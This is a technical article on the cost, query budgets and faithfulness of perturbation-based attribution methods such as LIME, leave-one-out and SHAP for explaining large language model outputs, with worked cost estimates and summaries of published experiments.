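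Caching can lower the cost of text that comes before the contract. Suppose a prompt has 6,000 tokens of fixed instructions followed by a 2,000-token document, and only the document's sentences get scores. At full price, 1,000 queries to Astra again cost $64. With the instructions cached, they cost about $18.50: $2.40 for the instructions, $16 for the document, and 6 cents to store the instructions. If the document came before the instructions, caching would save almost nothing. Leave-one-out can reuse more, since each of its queries matches the original document up to the missing unit, and *AttriBoT* takes advantage of this.

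Reasoning tokens, the text that some models write before they answer, also raise the bill. Astra always produces them, and TrustList notes that the API rejects requests to switch them off. Customers pay for these tokens as output, so a classification query to such a model can't be kept cheap by limiting it to one output token. If the model wrote 500 reasoning tokens for each masked input, 1,000 queries would produce 500,000, at a cost of $20. For the 2,000-token input, this would more than double the $16 in the table, even if each answer was a single word.

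Astra also doubles its input price for the whole request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. For a 300,000-token case file, 1,000 queries at full length would cost $4,800. If random deletion halved every query, all of them would fall below the threshold and the total would be $1,200. That is still a lot for one explanation, as much because of the file's length as the choice of model. With leave-one-out, both N and T grow with the length of the document.

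The total cost also grows with the number of outputs to explain. Liu and colleagues explained the outputs of several models on 3,731 inputs from their three main datasets. At 1,000 queries per input, LIME alone needs about 3.7 million queries per model. The whole study, which also used Kernel SHAP and included further experiments, required about $20,000 in API fees and 3,000 hours of GPU time. That is a normal budget for a large research project but more than many students can afford, so cost is a much stronger objection to systematic studies than to explaining one puzzling answer.

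### Why the size of the model cancels out

Dollar amounts alone can be misleading, because a large model's answers are expensive too. Suppose a model reads a prompt of T tokens and writes a response of m tokens. It processes T + m tokens in total, which takes about 2P(T + m) operations. A query that scores the same response after a masked input of full length also processes T + m tokens. The computation for N queries, as a multiple of the computation for the original answer, is therefore

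N × 2P(T + m) / 2P(T + m) = N.

The parameter count P cancels when the computation for an explanation is divided by the computation for one answer. A thousand queries with the full prompt therefore take as much computation as a thousand answers, whether the model has 8 billion parameters or 405 billion. Deleting text from the prompt lowers this ratio, but the ratio still doesn't depend on model size. With a 2,000-token prompt, a 300-token response and half of the prompt missing from the average query, each query processes 1,300 tokens instead of 2,300, and a thousand queries take as much computation as about 565 answers.

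The main weakness in the premise that queries to large models are too expensive is that the number of queries, not the size of the model, determines how much more computation an explanation takes than the answer itself. If a thousandfold increase is unacceptable for a large model, it is just as unacceptable for a small model that answers millions of questions a day. People tolerate it for small models because each query takes so little computation that a thousand of them still don't take much.

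### Scoring a response and generating one

The calculation above counts operations, and that count is the same whether a query scores the original response or generates a new one. Generation needs a forward pass for each new token, but the system stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each pass after the first processes only one new token.

The two take very different amounts of time, however. To produce each new token, the GPUs have to read all the active parameters from memory, and they can't start on a token until they have generated the one before it. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second. Sixteen of them together need about 15 milliseconds to read the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, so 300 tokens take at least 4.5 seconds. The chips' arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

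When scoring a response that is already known, the GPUs can read the parameters once and apply them to all 2,300 tokens of the prompt and response together. Arithmetic is then the bottleneck, and takes about 0.3 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Generating the response takes roughly sixteen times as long, about 4.8 seconds, including a quarter of a second to process the prompt. A thousand scoring queries would keep these GPUs busy for about as long as generating 60 responses one at a time.

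A busy provider narrows the gap by generating many customers' responses together, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every response. Prices give a rough idea of how much of the gap remains. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for Astra, Sol and Luna, four times as much for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only 1.7 times as much for DeepSeek-V4 Pro at the December price.

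If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, an answer with 2,000 tokens of input and 300 of output costs as much as 3,500 input tokens. Scoring that answer would cost as much as 2,300 input tokens, or 1,300 if half of the prompt is deleted. A thousand scoring queries would then cost as much as generating about 660 answers if the prompt keeps its full length, or 370 if half of it is deleted. These figures assume that the provider scores text supplied by the customer and charges for it as input. If a service returns only text, the customer has to pay for a new response to every masked input, including any reasoning.

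### When a thousand answers are too many

The multiple is the same at every model size, so whether it is acceptable depends on how many outputs need explaining and how much is at stake. Explaining every answer with 1,000 full-length queries would take about a thousand times a company's present computing power, and no company would do that for a chatbot. Explaining one answer in every thousand, to look for faults like those found with LIME in the newsgroup classifier, would roughly double the company's computing bill. For a single answer about an important contract, even the undiscounted $64 is less than many lawyers charge for an hour.

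Model size and price still matter to people with a fixed budget. Explaining one 2,000-token input costs $16 with Astra, and the same money would pay for 80 such explanations with Luna. But someone who has to explain Astra's answers can't assume that querying Luna would give the same scores.

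## How many queries an explanation needs

Some published experiments with these methods use 25 queries per explanation, and others use more than 36,000. The cost of a reliable explanation depends heavily on which end of this range it needs.

### Fitting many weights to few queries

A linear surrogate for d units has d + 1 unknowns (one weight per unit and an intercept), and each query supplies one equation. With fewer than d + 1 queries, infinitely many surrogates fit the data exactly, and they can differ completely in which units they weight most heavily. With exactly d + 1 queries, there is usually one exact fit, but it absorbs interactions that a linear surrogate can't represent, such as the joint effect of "not" and "bad", by giving units large spurious weights. More queries let these errors average out.

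What counts is therefore the number of queries per unit, N/d. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, a paper by the group that estimated LIME's price with GPT-4o, call this ratio the sample density. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved how much error a low density causes. Let σ² be the average squared error of the best possible linear surrogate. No fitting method that has to work for any set of d weights can guarantee an average extra error, on new inputs, below

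σ² × d / (N − d + 1)

The table shows the highest average R² that such a method could guarantee if there are 100 unknown weights and the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.9.

| Queries | Queries per weight | Extra error, as a multiple of σ² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | −9.1 |
| 110 | 1.1 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 150 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
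| 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With 110 queries, the surrogate predicts no better than a constant, even though a good surrogate exists. With 1,000 it is nearly as good as it can get, and going up to LIME's default of 5,000 adds about 0.01. These figures are only a guide, because Mourtada's formula treats the leftover error as random noise, whereas a model's departures from linearity are always the same for the same masked input.

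### Runs that disagree

LIME chooses its masked inputs at random, so a second run on the same input gives somewhat different scores. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME twice on one photograph with 16,384 queries each time, changing only the random seed. The two explanations had a Jaccard index of 0.38, which is the number of regions highlighted by both runs divided by the number highlighted by at least one. If each run had highlighted ten regions, they would have shared five or six.

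The main cause of that result was the kernel, so it doesn't prove that 16,384 queries are too few. With the narrow width that Tan and colleagues used, an image with one region missing gets a weight of about one ten-millionth. If the image has 20 regions and each is equally likely to be kept or masked, only about one masked image in 50,000 has fewer than two regions missing. Most runs of 16,384 queries would include no such image, so nearly all of the queries have almost no effect on the fit, and LIME's penalty on large coefficients dominates it. LIME's default kernel for text is much wider, so this failure doesn't apply to text.

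Tan and colleagues instead drew masked images close to the original from the start, and report that this raised the Jaccard index to 1.00 with the same number of queries. By their formula, though, the width they used would remove each region only about once in nine million draws. If the experiment followed that formula, nearly every "masked" image was the intact photograph, and the two runs may have agreed because neither yielded much information.

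On other images, LIME has been fairly stable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran it ten times on each of 100 images and measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the top ten regions. Agreement averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The evidence from text is more worrying. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran Kernel SHAP with five random seeds on BERT's classifications of 500 restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs. BERT classified the pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives the average rank correlation between two runs and the average number of top-five tokens they shared.

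| Queries | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: shared top five | Pairs: correlation | Pairs: shared top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 |

With 200 queries, about one of the five highest-ranked words in a review would appear in the top five again on a second run. Agreement between runs was worse for longer inputs and had already fallen noticeably at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that a moderately stable ranking usually takes thousands of queries.

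How a method uses its queries also matters. Another method of estimating Shapley values adds the words one at a time in 25 random orders. It reached a correlation of 0.84 on the reviews and took about one and a half times the computing time of the 8,000-query runs. Kernel SHAP may also be a poor choice when queries are limited, as it was in the tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. LIME's scores for text also depend on the number of queries. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) used explanations from the default 5,000 queries as a baseline and found that other sample sizes reduced similarity to that baseline by 16 to 28.5 percent on average, with larger changes for longer documents.

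### The zero scores on long documents

*Focus-LIME* reports the most striking failure. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, then used standard LIME with 1,000 queries to score every word of the document. Their example contract has 6,000 words, so LIME had one query for every six words. They expect queries spread over thousands of irrelevant words to produce noisy scores that hide the few words that matter, which they call "attribution dilution".

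Liu and colleagues scored the explanations with the deletion test, averaging the fall in the answer's probability over documents. For both models and both kinds of document, standard LIME scored 0 when they removed the top 10, 50 or 100 words, and its average score over all numbers from 1 to 100 was also 0. The answers did depend on a fairly small number of words. When they used a smaller model to pick out the relevant passages and ran LIME on the large model only within those, removing 10 words from a contract lowered the probability GPT-4o gave its answer by 0.22 on average, and removing 100 lowered it by 0.75.

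An exact zero is odd, because even random scores should do slightly better. Removing 100 of 6,000 words at random removes any given word one time in 60. If the answer depended on each of three words, such as "Governing", "Law" and "Illinois", random deletion would remove at least one of them in about 5 percent of contracts. If each of those cases produced a large fall, the average fall would be a few hundredths. Liu and colleagues call the zeros negligible scores, so they may have rounded them, but they report their other results to three decimal places.

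One possible explanation is that the regression could learn nothing from the masked contracts. When *Focus-LIME* scores words, it keeps each one with probability one half. If the standard LIME runs did the same across the whole contract, an average of one masked input in 4,096 would contain a given 12-word clause intact. GPT-4o might then give much the same answer for every masked contract, so all the weights would be close to zero and their order would be arbitrary. If the program broke ties by position, it might delete the words at the start of the contract, such as the title and the names of the parties.

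More queries alone would not solve that problem, as a second baseline also suggests. Liu and colleagues computed attribution scores with 10,000 queries to the smaller model, more than one per word, and tested them on the large models. The result was again 0 everywhere, although the change of model could be the reason. The experiment is good evidence that standard LIME fails on single words in long documents, but it doesn't show how many queries would be enough, or that any number would.

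Another comparison in the paper is hard to interpret. A version without the smaller model did about as well as the full method. For GPT-4o on contracts, the average fall was 0.489 without the smaller model and 0.481 with it. In one place the paper describes this version as masking words across the full document, as standard LIME does. Elsewhere it mentions a comparison in which the large model does the narrowing down of the text, which takes more queries. The second description fits the results much better.

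This collapse does not occur on short texts. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and film reviews averaging 228 words, keeping the least important words and masking the others increased the average fall by 11.4 percent. Even this figure probably overstates the gain, because Liu and colleagues tried a series of smaller sets of words and compared the best of them with standard LIME.

### When only a few units matter

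Least squares estimates a separate effect for every unit, but often only a few units have one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from news and Wikipedia articles, and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement in the response by at least a factor of two. Even long articles usually had only a handful of relevant sentences.

Suppose only one of 98 sentences matters. Each query keeps a random half of the sentences, and whether or not the response stays probable, the result rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Seven queries therefore reduce 98 candidates to about one, whereas least squares needs at least 99 queries to determine all the weights and the intercept.

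Lasso can do this for several relevant units at once because it penalises the total size of the weights. Many surrogates may fit a small set of queries about equally well, and the penalty favours the one with the smallest total. If removing a sentence lowers the target score by 4, a single weight of 4 on that sentence explains the data. Explaining the same data with other sentences that happened to be missing from some of the same masked inputs usually takes a larger total.

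Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many measurements Lasso needs to identify the relevant units. For s relevant units out of d, *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) gives the threshold as

N = 2s × ln(d − s)

In large problems, Lasso almost always succeeds with more queries than this and almost always fails with fewer. The total number of units has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. In ContextCite's Antarctica example, two of the 98 sentences mattered, so the threshold is 18 queries, and 32 were enough. The threshold would be 90 with ten relevant sentences and 253 with 30, which is more than the 99 queries leave-one-out needs.

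The threshold is optimistic for real prompts. The proof assumes measurements drawn from a normal distribution, while a masked input only records whether each unit is present. Noise can also still hide very small effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a related theorem for their masking method, in which the number of queries also grows in proportion to s and the logarithm of d. ContextCite's scores kept improving up to 256 queries, so 32 is enough to find the main sentences but not to estimate the scores precisely.

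### The n log n rule

A common rule of thumb is to increase the number of queries in proportion to d log d, where d is the number of units. Butler and colleagues used multiples of d × log₂(d) in their ProxySPEX experiments so that short and long texts would be about equally hard.

| Multiplier | 100 units | 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,329 | 9,216 |
| 4 | 2,658 | 18,432 |
| 6 | 3,986 | 27,648 |
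| 8 | 5,315 | 36,864 |

At Astra's input price, explaining an output for a 2,000-token prompt with 100 units would cost between $21 and $85, while 32 queries would cost 51 cents.

The rule follows from the same kind of theory as the Lasso threshold, plus an assumption that the number of things that matter grows in proportion to the number of units. Butler and colleagues call it a heuristic and say that the theory doesn't apply directly. The assumption is reasonable for a film review, since a longer one contains more opinions, but not for a contract with a single relevant clause. Doubling the contract's length with irrelevant schedules more than doubles the number of queries under the rule, but raises the Lasso threshold for two relevant units by only about three queries.

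Butler and colleagues also chose these budgets for the harder problem of finding combinations of units that act together. In their tests, the R² of an ordinary Lasso surrogate levelled off as the number of queries grew, while their own method's R² kept rising. So the larger multipliers are a poor guide to how many queries it takes to compute one score per unit.

Some studies set the query budget at a round number. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) ran LIME on every possible masked version of a prompt, up to a maximum of 1,000. Their prompts averaged about 15 sentences, so LIME nearly always used all 1,000 queries, or about 67 per sentence, where leave-one-out would need about 16 in total. To compare explanations, they measured how much better Llama-3.1-8B preserved a statement when it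 saw only the selected sentences than when it saw only the rest. LIME scored 0.149 and leave-one-out 0.123, a modest gain for about sixty times as many queries.

The choice of 1,000 queries per prompt also affects how Rezaee and colleagues compare LIME with their proposed network, which predicts the scores after training on 20,000 queries. They calculate that the network uses fewer queries in total than LIME after 20 prompts. If LIME used ten queries per sentence, or 150 per prompt, this would take 133 prompts.

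### One contract at three levels of detail

The low and high estimates are compatible because they apply to different numbers of units and of relevant units. Both numbers depend on how finely the user divides the text. For example, a contract of 6,000 words (about 8,000 tokens) might have 60 paragraphs of five 20-word sentences each. If the model's answer depends on 20 words, which are in three sentences in two paragraphs, then the relevant units are 2 of 60 paragraphs, 3 of 300 sentences, or 20 of 6,000 words.

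| | Paragraphs | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 60 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Relevant units | 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Queries per unit if N = 1,000 | 17 | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| Lasso threshold | 16 | 34 | 348 |
| Leave-one-out | 61 | 301 | 6,001 |
| Ten queries per unit | 600 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| n log n with multiplier 2 | 709 | 4,937 | 150,609 |

A full-length query to Astra costs 6.4 cents here, so the costs in the table range from about $1 to more than $9,600 for explaining the same answer about the same contract. Scoring single words in a long document takes a great many queries, unless the user is willing to rely on sparsity. When a few paragraphs or sentences account for the answer, scoring paragraphs does not take a great many queries, and scoring sentences usually doesn't either.

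Standard LIME failed on contracts like this one, although by the Lasso threshold 1,000 queries should have been plenty even for words. The threshold assumes that the effects of the relevant units add up, which is much less true of words than of sentences. If each unit is kept with probability one half, a 20-word sentence stays intact in half of the masked inputs when the units are sentences, but in about one in a million when they are words. Deleting fewer words helps. If each word is kept with probability 0.95, the sentence stays intact in 36 percent of masked inputs. But each word is then missing from only one input in 20, so an equally precise score takes about five times as many queries if the leftover error stays the same.

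Starting with large units is often cheaper. Leave-one-out on the 60 paragraphs costs about $4, and scoring each of the 100 words in the most important paragraph costs another $6.40. For a question about governing law, a reader may not need the second step, since they can read the paragraph in less than a minute.

The right number of queries is hard to choose in advance because nobody knows how many units matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few masked inputs out of the fit and checking the surrogate's predictions on them. A user can then add queries in batches until the predictions stop improving. For this contract, 50 test queries would cost $3.20.

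## Whether the scores reflect what the model does

Unlimited queries would remove the sampling noise from LIME's scores, but the scores could still describe the model incorrectly. Researchers have proved that the scores describe the model correctly for a few simple kinds of text classifier.

### Where LIME is provably right

Mardaoui and Garreau analysed classifiers that read a document as a list of TF-IDF weights (short for term frequency and inverse document frequency). A word has a high weight if it is frequent in the document but rare in the collection the document comes from. For a word that occurs m times in the document and appears in n of the collection's N documents, the raw weight is

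m × [ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1]

Each final weight is the raw weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared raw weights. In a collection of 999 documents, a word like "the" that appears in all of them has a raw weight of 1 per occurrence, while a word that appears in only nine has a raw weight of 5.6 per occurrence.

A linear classifier multiplies each weight by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, so anyone can read off what each word contributed. For such a classifier, Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's score for word j is approximately

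1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ

where λⱼ is the word's coefficient and φⱼ its TF-IDF weight in the original document. A word with a coefficient of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the output, and LIME gives it about 0.82. The constant exceeds 1 because deleting other words shrinks the denominator of the TF-IDF formula, so the surviving words count for more in the masked texts than in the original. It is the same for every word, so the scores have the right order and the right relative sizes.

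The proof assumes many queries, equal weight for all masked inputs, no limit on the number of words in the explanation, and a document in which no single word dominates. LIME's default settings instead give more weight to masked inputs closer to the original document, but the scores still matched the formula closely in 100 runs with these settings on a document of 29 distinct words.

Mardaoui and Garreau also analysed small decision trees. One outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. For a long review and equal weights, their formulas give about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two words, and almost nothing for the rest of the review, so LIME finds the three words the tree uses. But if the review contains all three, deleting "about" doesn't change the output, because "food" is enough. The score of 0.2 comes entirely from masked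 texts in which "food" is missing.

These results don't carry over to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads tokens in order, and a word's effect depends on the words around it, so there is no coefficient to compare a score with. Mardaoui and Garreau also prove, more generally, that LIME's scores approach fixed values as the number of queries grows, provided the classifier's output is bounded. The regression uses only the outputs, so the argument should also work for a transformer. However, it establishes only that runs with enough queries will agree with each other, and the fixed values could still describe the model poorly.

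### Words that act together

One reason they might be is that a linear surrogate has no way to represent combinations of words. Kang and colleagues describe these with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the target score exactly as a sum over sets of units:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|

Here S is the set of units present in a masked input, T runs over all possible sets of units, and |S ∩ T| is the number of units in T that are present. Each term adds the coefficient F(T) when that number is even and subtracts it when the number is odd. The coefficient of a single unit is its Banzhaf value divided by −2. The coefficient of a larger set captures an effect that its units have only in combination.

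The squared coefficients, excluding the one for the empty set, add up to the variance of the target score over all masked inputs. The highest R² that a linear surrogate can reach over all masked inputs, however many queries it uses, is therefore the single units' share of that total. For "not bad film", the coefficients are −0.15 for "not", 0.2 for the pair "not" and "bad", and zero for everything else, so the limit is 0.0225/0.0625 = 0.36.

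The SPEX method looks for the large coefficients directly, assuming there are few of them. It chooses masked inputs in a pattern that makes the coefficients add together in groups. When a group contains only one large coefficient, the sign flips caused by shifting the pattern reveal which units that coefficient belongs to. SPEX decodes these flips with an error-correcting code, a telecommunications technique for recovering messages from a noisy channel. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, but it is already about 20,000 for 100 units.

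On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, Kang and colleagues predicted the outputs for masked inputs up to 20 percent better with SPEX than with one score per unit. They also used SPEX to examine a mistake by GPT-4o mini on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever can only strain the person who pulls it. The model rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 percent of the time. Shapley values were most negative for the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative effect from the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

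ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a set of units has a large coefficient, the smaller sets inside it usually do too. For each of the largest coefficients on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with one unit fewer and counted how many were also among the largest. On average, more than 80 percent were. They use this regularity as follows:

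1. Query the model on masked inputs chosen at random.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients, which takes no further queries, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests.

Trees suit this kind of structure because they split on one word and then on a second within each branch. They easily detect a pair of words if one of them also matters alone.

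With the same queries, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 percent higher on average than Lasso's. Removing the units ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20 percent more than removing those Lasso selected. For a 2,000-token prompt with 100 units, ProxySPEX's roughly 2,000 queries would cost $32 at Astra's full input price, compared with $320 for SPEX.

This is a good reply to the objection that words interact, but it has limits. The language models in these fidelity tests had at most 8 billion parameters. The trees also do poorly when a combination matters but none of its parts do. And a list of 200 coefficients for sets of words is much harder to read than ten highlighted words, as Butler and colleagues acknowledge. Converting the coefficients into Shapley values averages the interactions away again. For someone who wants a readable explanation, ProxySPEX may be more useful as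 a check. If it predicts the model much better than the linear surrogate does, the highlighted words leave out something important, and larger units might help.

### Unnatural inputs

Masking also produces text that people rarely write. Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can leave "movie bad", and a model's output for such a fragment may depend more on the broken grammar than on which words are missing. This is mostly a problem when the units are single words.

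In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fill the gaps with fluent text instead. They choose which words to keep and have a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replace the others. They instruct Claude to preserve the classifier's original label in half of the new texts and to change it in the other half. The classifier then labels the new texts, and a weighted linear fit gives the scores, as in LIME. Each explanation uses only 20 new texts.

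They compared the scores with words that human annotators had marked in 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets. They measured the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, which is about 0.5 for random scores. The comparison included PartitionSHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. It also included LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely.

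| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's result on ungrammatical sentences to the broken text carrying no signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores without signal would get about 0.5, and LIME got about 0.25.

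A more serious problem is that agreement with annotators measures only how plausible the scores seem to people. LIME-LLM may do well on it partly because Claude is good at predicting which words people find important. When the aim is to change the label, the procedure tends to mask words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and Claude writes replacements meant to change the label. The classifiers were all versions of BERT, so the experiment also provides little evidence about large models.

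How much the added cost matters depends on the size of the target model. Each explanation took one call to Claude, averaging 844 input and 1,806 output tokens, and all 150 took just under an hour. That is a lot of extra computation for explaining a model as small as BERT, but at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices such a call would cost about two cents. If 20 queries were enough for a large target model, fluent replacement would be much cheaper than LIME with its default of 5,000 queries. Mihaila and colleagues haven't tested fluent replacement on long documents, where 20 queries would probably be too few.

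In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) provide better evidence that the method of removing words matters. They tested attention and gradient scores, not LIME's, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20 percent of tokens with the highest scores and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then measured how much of the original prediction remained and compared this with the results for 50 random token sets of the same size.

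On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores for a Llama 3.2 model beat 86.4 percent of the random sets when the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6 percent when they were replaced. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same data, the figures were 77.3 and 77.5 percent. Basu and Chakraborty reasonably treat agreement between deletion and replacement as stronger evidence than either test alone. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the choice between the two changed the conclusion about attention scores in five. But their test removes four fifths of the text, so it probably exaggerates the problem for methods that delete only a few units at a time.

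They also found no correlation between beating the random sets and agreeing with human highlights. They had about 400 examples for each of three models, enough to detect a moderate correlation but not a very weak one. This is another reason not to read LIME-LLM's results as evidence of faithfulness.

A different solution is to train the model on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which learns by restoring tokens that have been replaced with a mask symbol. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so the model learns to treat the symbol as missing information, and masked inputs are not unusual for it. On benchmarks, it came within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. This is promising for future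 models, but it doesn't help explain answers from existing ones.

### Questions that additive scores can't answer

Even with natural inputs and no interactions between words, a list of scores may not contain the information a user wants. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods with two properties:

- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a baseline, which is a chosen distribution of comparison inputs.
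- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values, as SHAP computes them, and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorems don't cover it.

The theorems are about how the output changes when feature j moves by up to δ from its actual value xⱼ while the other features stay fixed. Let g₀ and g₁ be two possible answers, for instance that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. There are two assumptions:

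1. Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains the range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the baseline gives positive probability to the part of the interval outside that range.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each behaviour g, it includes every function that equals g whenever feature j is within δ of xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and that is piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere.

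Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption if g is itself piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues first prove that a feature's score does not restrict how the model behaves as that feature varies near its input value. For any behaviour g and any number φ, the class contains a model that follows g when feature j is within δ of xⱼ, and for which every complete and linear method gives feature j the score φ.

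Their main theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and has to choose between g₀ and g₁. Specificity is the user's lowest probability of choosing correctly over all models that follow g₀, and sensitivity is the lowest over all models that follow g₁. For any rule the user might adopt,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the scores has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof uses two models with the same scores, one that follows g₀ and one that follows g₁. A rule based on the scores can't distinguish them, so making it more reliable for one model makes it less reliable for the other.

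For example, suppose a loan model uses only one feature, income. It gives an applicant who earns $50,000 a 0.8 probability of approval, and the baseline is an applicant who earns $20,000 and has a probability of 0.3. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.5, the difference between the two probabilities. The score is the same whether the probability rises or falls between $45,000 and $55,000, so the applicant can't use it to predict whether a small raise would help.

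These are worst-case results, and the scores might be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if the output would rise with a feature, and if it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better on the image datasets. Their version of LIME added small random numbers to the features instead of deleting them, and they did not test text.

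The theorems do not apply to several local questions. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient reliably distinguishes models that respond from models that barely do, but complete and linear methods are still not guaranteed to do so.

Querying the model directly also works. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by at least ε somewhere within δ. With n random queries, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real change with a probability of at least

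1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92 percent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

The theorems also don't cover deleting a word. They require a feature with a continuous range, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of deleting one word alone.

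Shapley values still don't answer that question, because they also average in the word's effect when other words are missing. No score based on deletion measures the effect of replacing a word, as with "bittersweet" in the student experiment.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof relies on there being equally good models that use different features, so the result matters most to people who use a model to learn about their data, and less to someone explaining one answer from one fixed model.

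The theorems are a strong reason not to read a Shapley value as a prediction about small changes. They matter much less when deletion is used to find out which paragraph of a contract an answer depends on, because the user can delete the paragraph and check whether the answer changes.

### Whether explanations get worse as models grow

None of these objections depends on the number of parameters, but larger models might use words in more complicated ways. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, looked for such an effect in four sizes of DeBERTaV3, a family of language models with 22 to 304 million parameters. They explained 100 outputs per model on each of three datasets: e-SNLI, the similar MNLI, and CoS-e, a set of commonsense questions.

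In the table below, "overlap" is the Jaccard index between the words LIME highlighted and the words human annotators highlighted. "Drop" is the deletion test result, averaged over several amounts of deletion.

| Measure | Dataset | Extra small | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | e-SNLI | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| Overlap | CoS-e | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |
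| Drop | MNLI | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| Drop | e-SNLI | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| Drop | CoS-e | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |

The larger models were more accurate, but their explanations agreed no better with people's. A more accurate model need not rely on the words people would mark, so this doesn't show that LIME's scores and the models' actual reasoning had diverged, though Heyen and colleagues took it as a sign that they had. The difference in accuracy was also small on e-SNLI, where the smallest model scored 92.0 percent and the largest 93.2.

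The drop suggests the opposite, that explanations are better for larger models, but only the rise on CoS-e is clearly larger than chance would produce. Heyen and colleagues themselves doubted this measure. Many sentence pairs have the label "neutral", meaning that the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. Deleting important words from such a pair often leaves another neutral pair, so the drop can be small even if LIME found the right words. A larger model may also start out more confident, so its probability can fall further.

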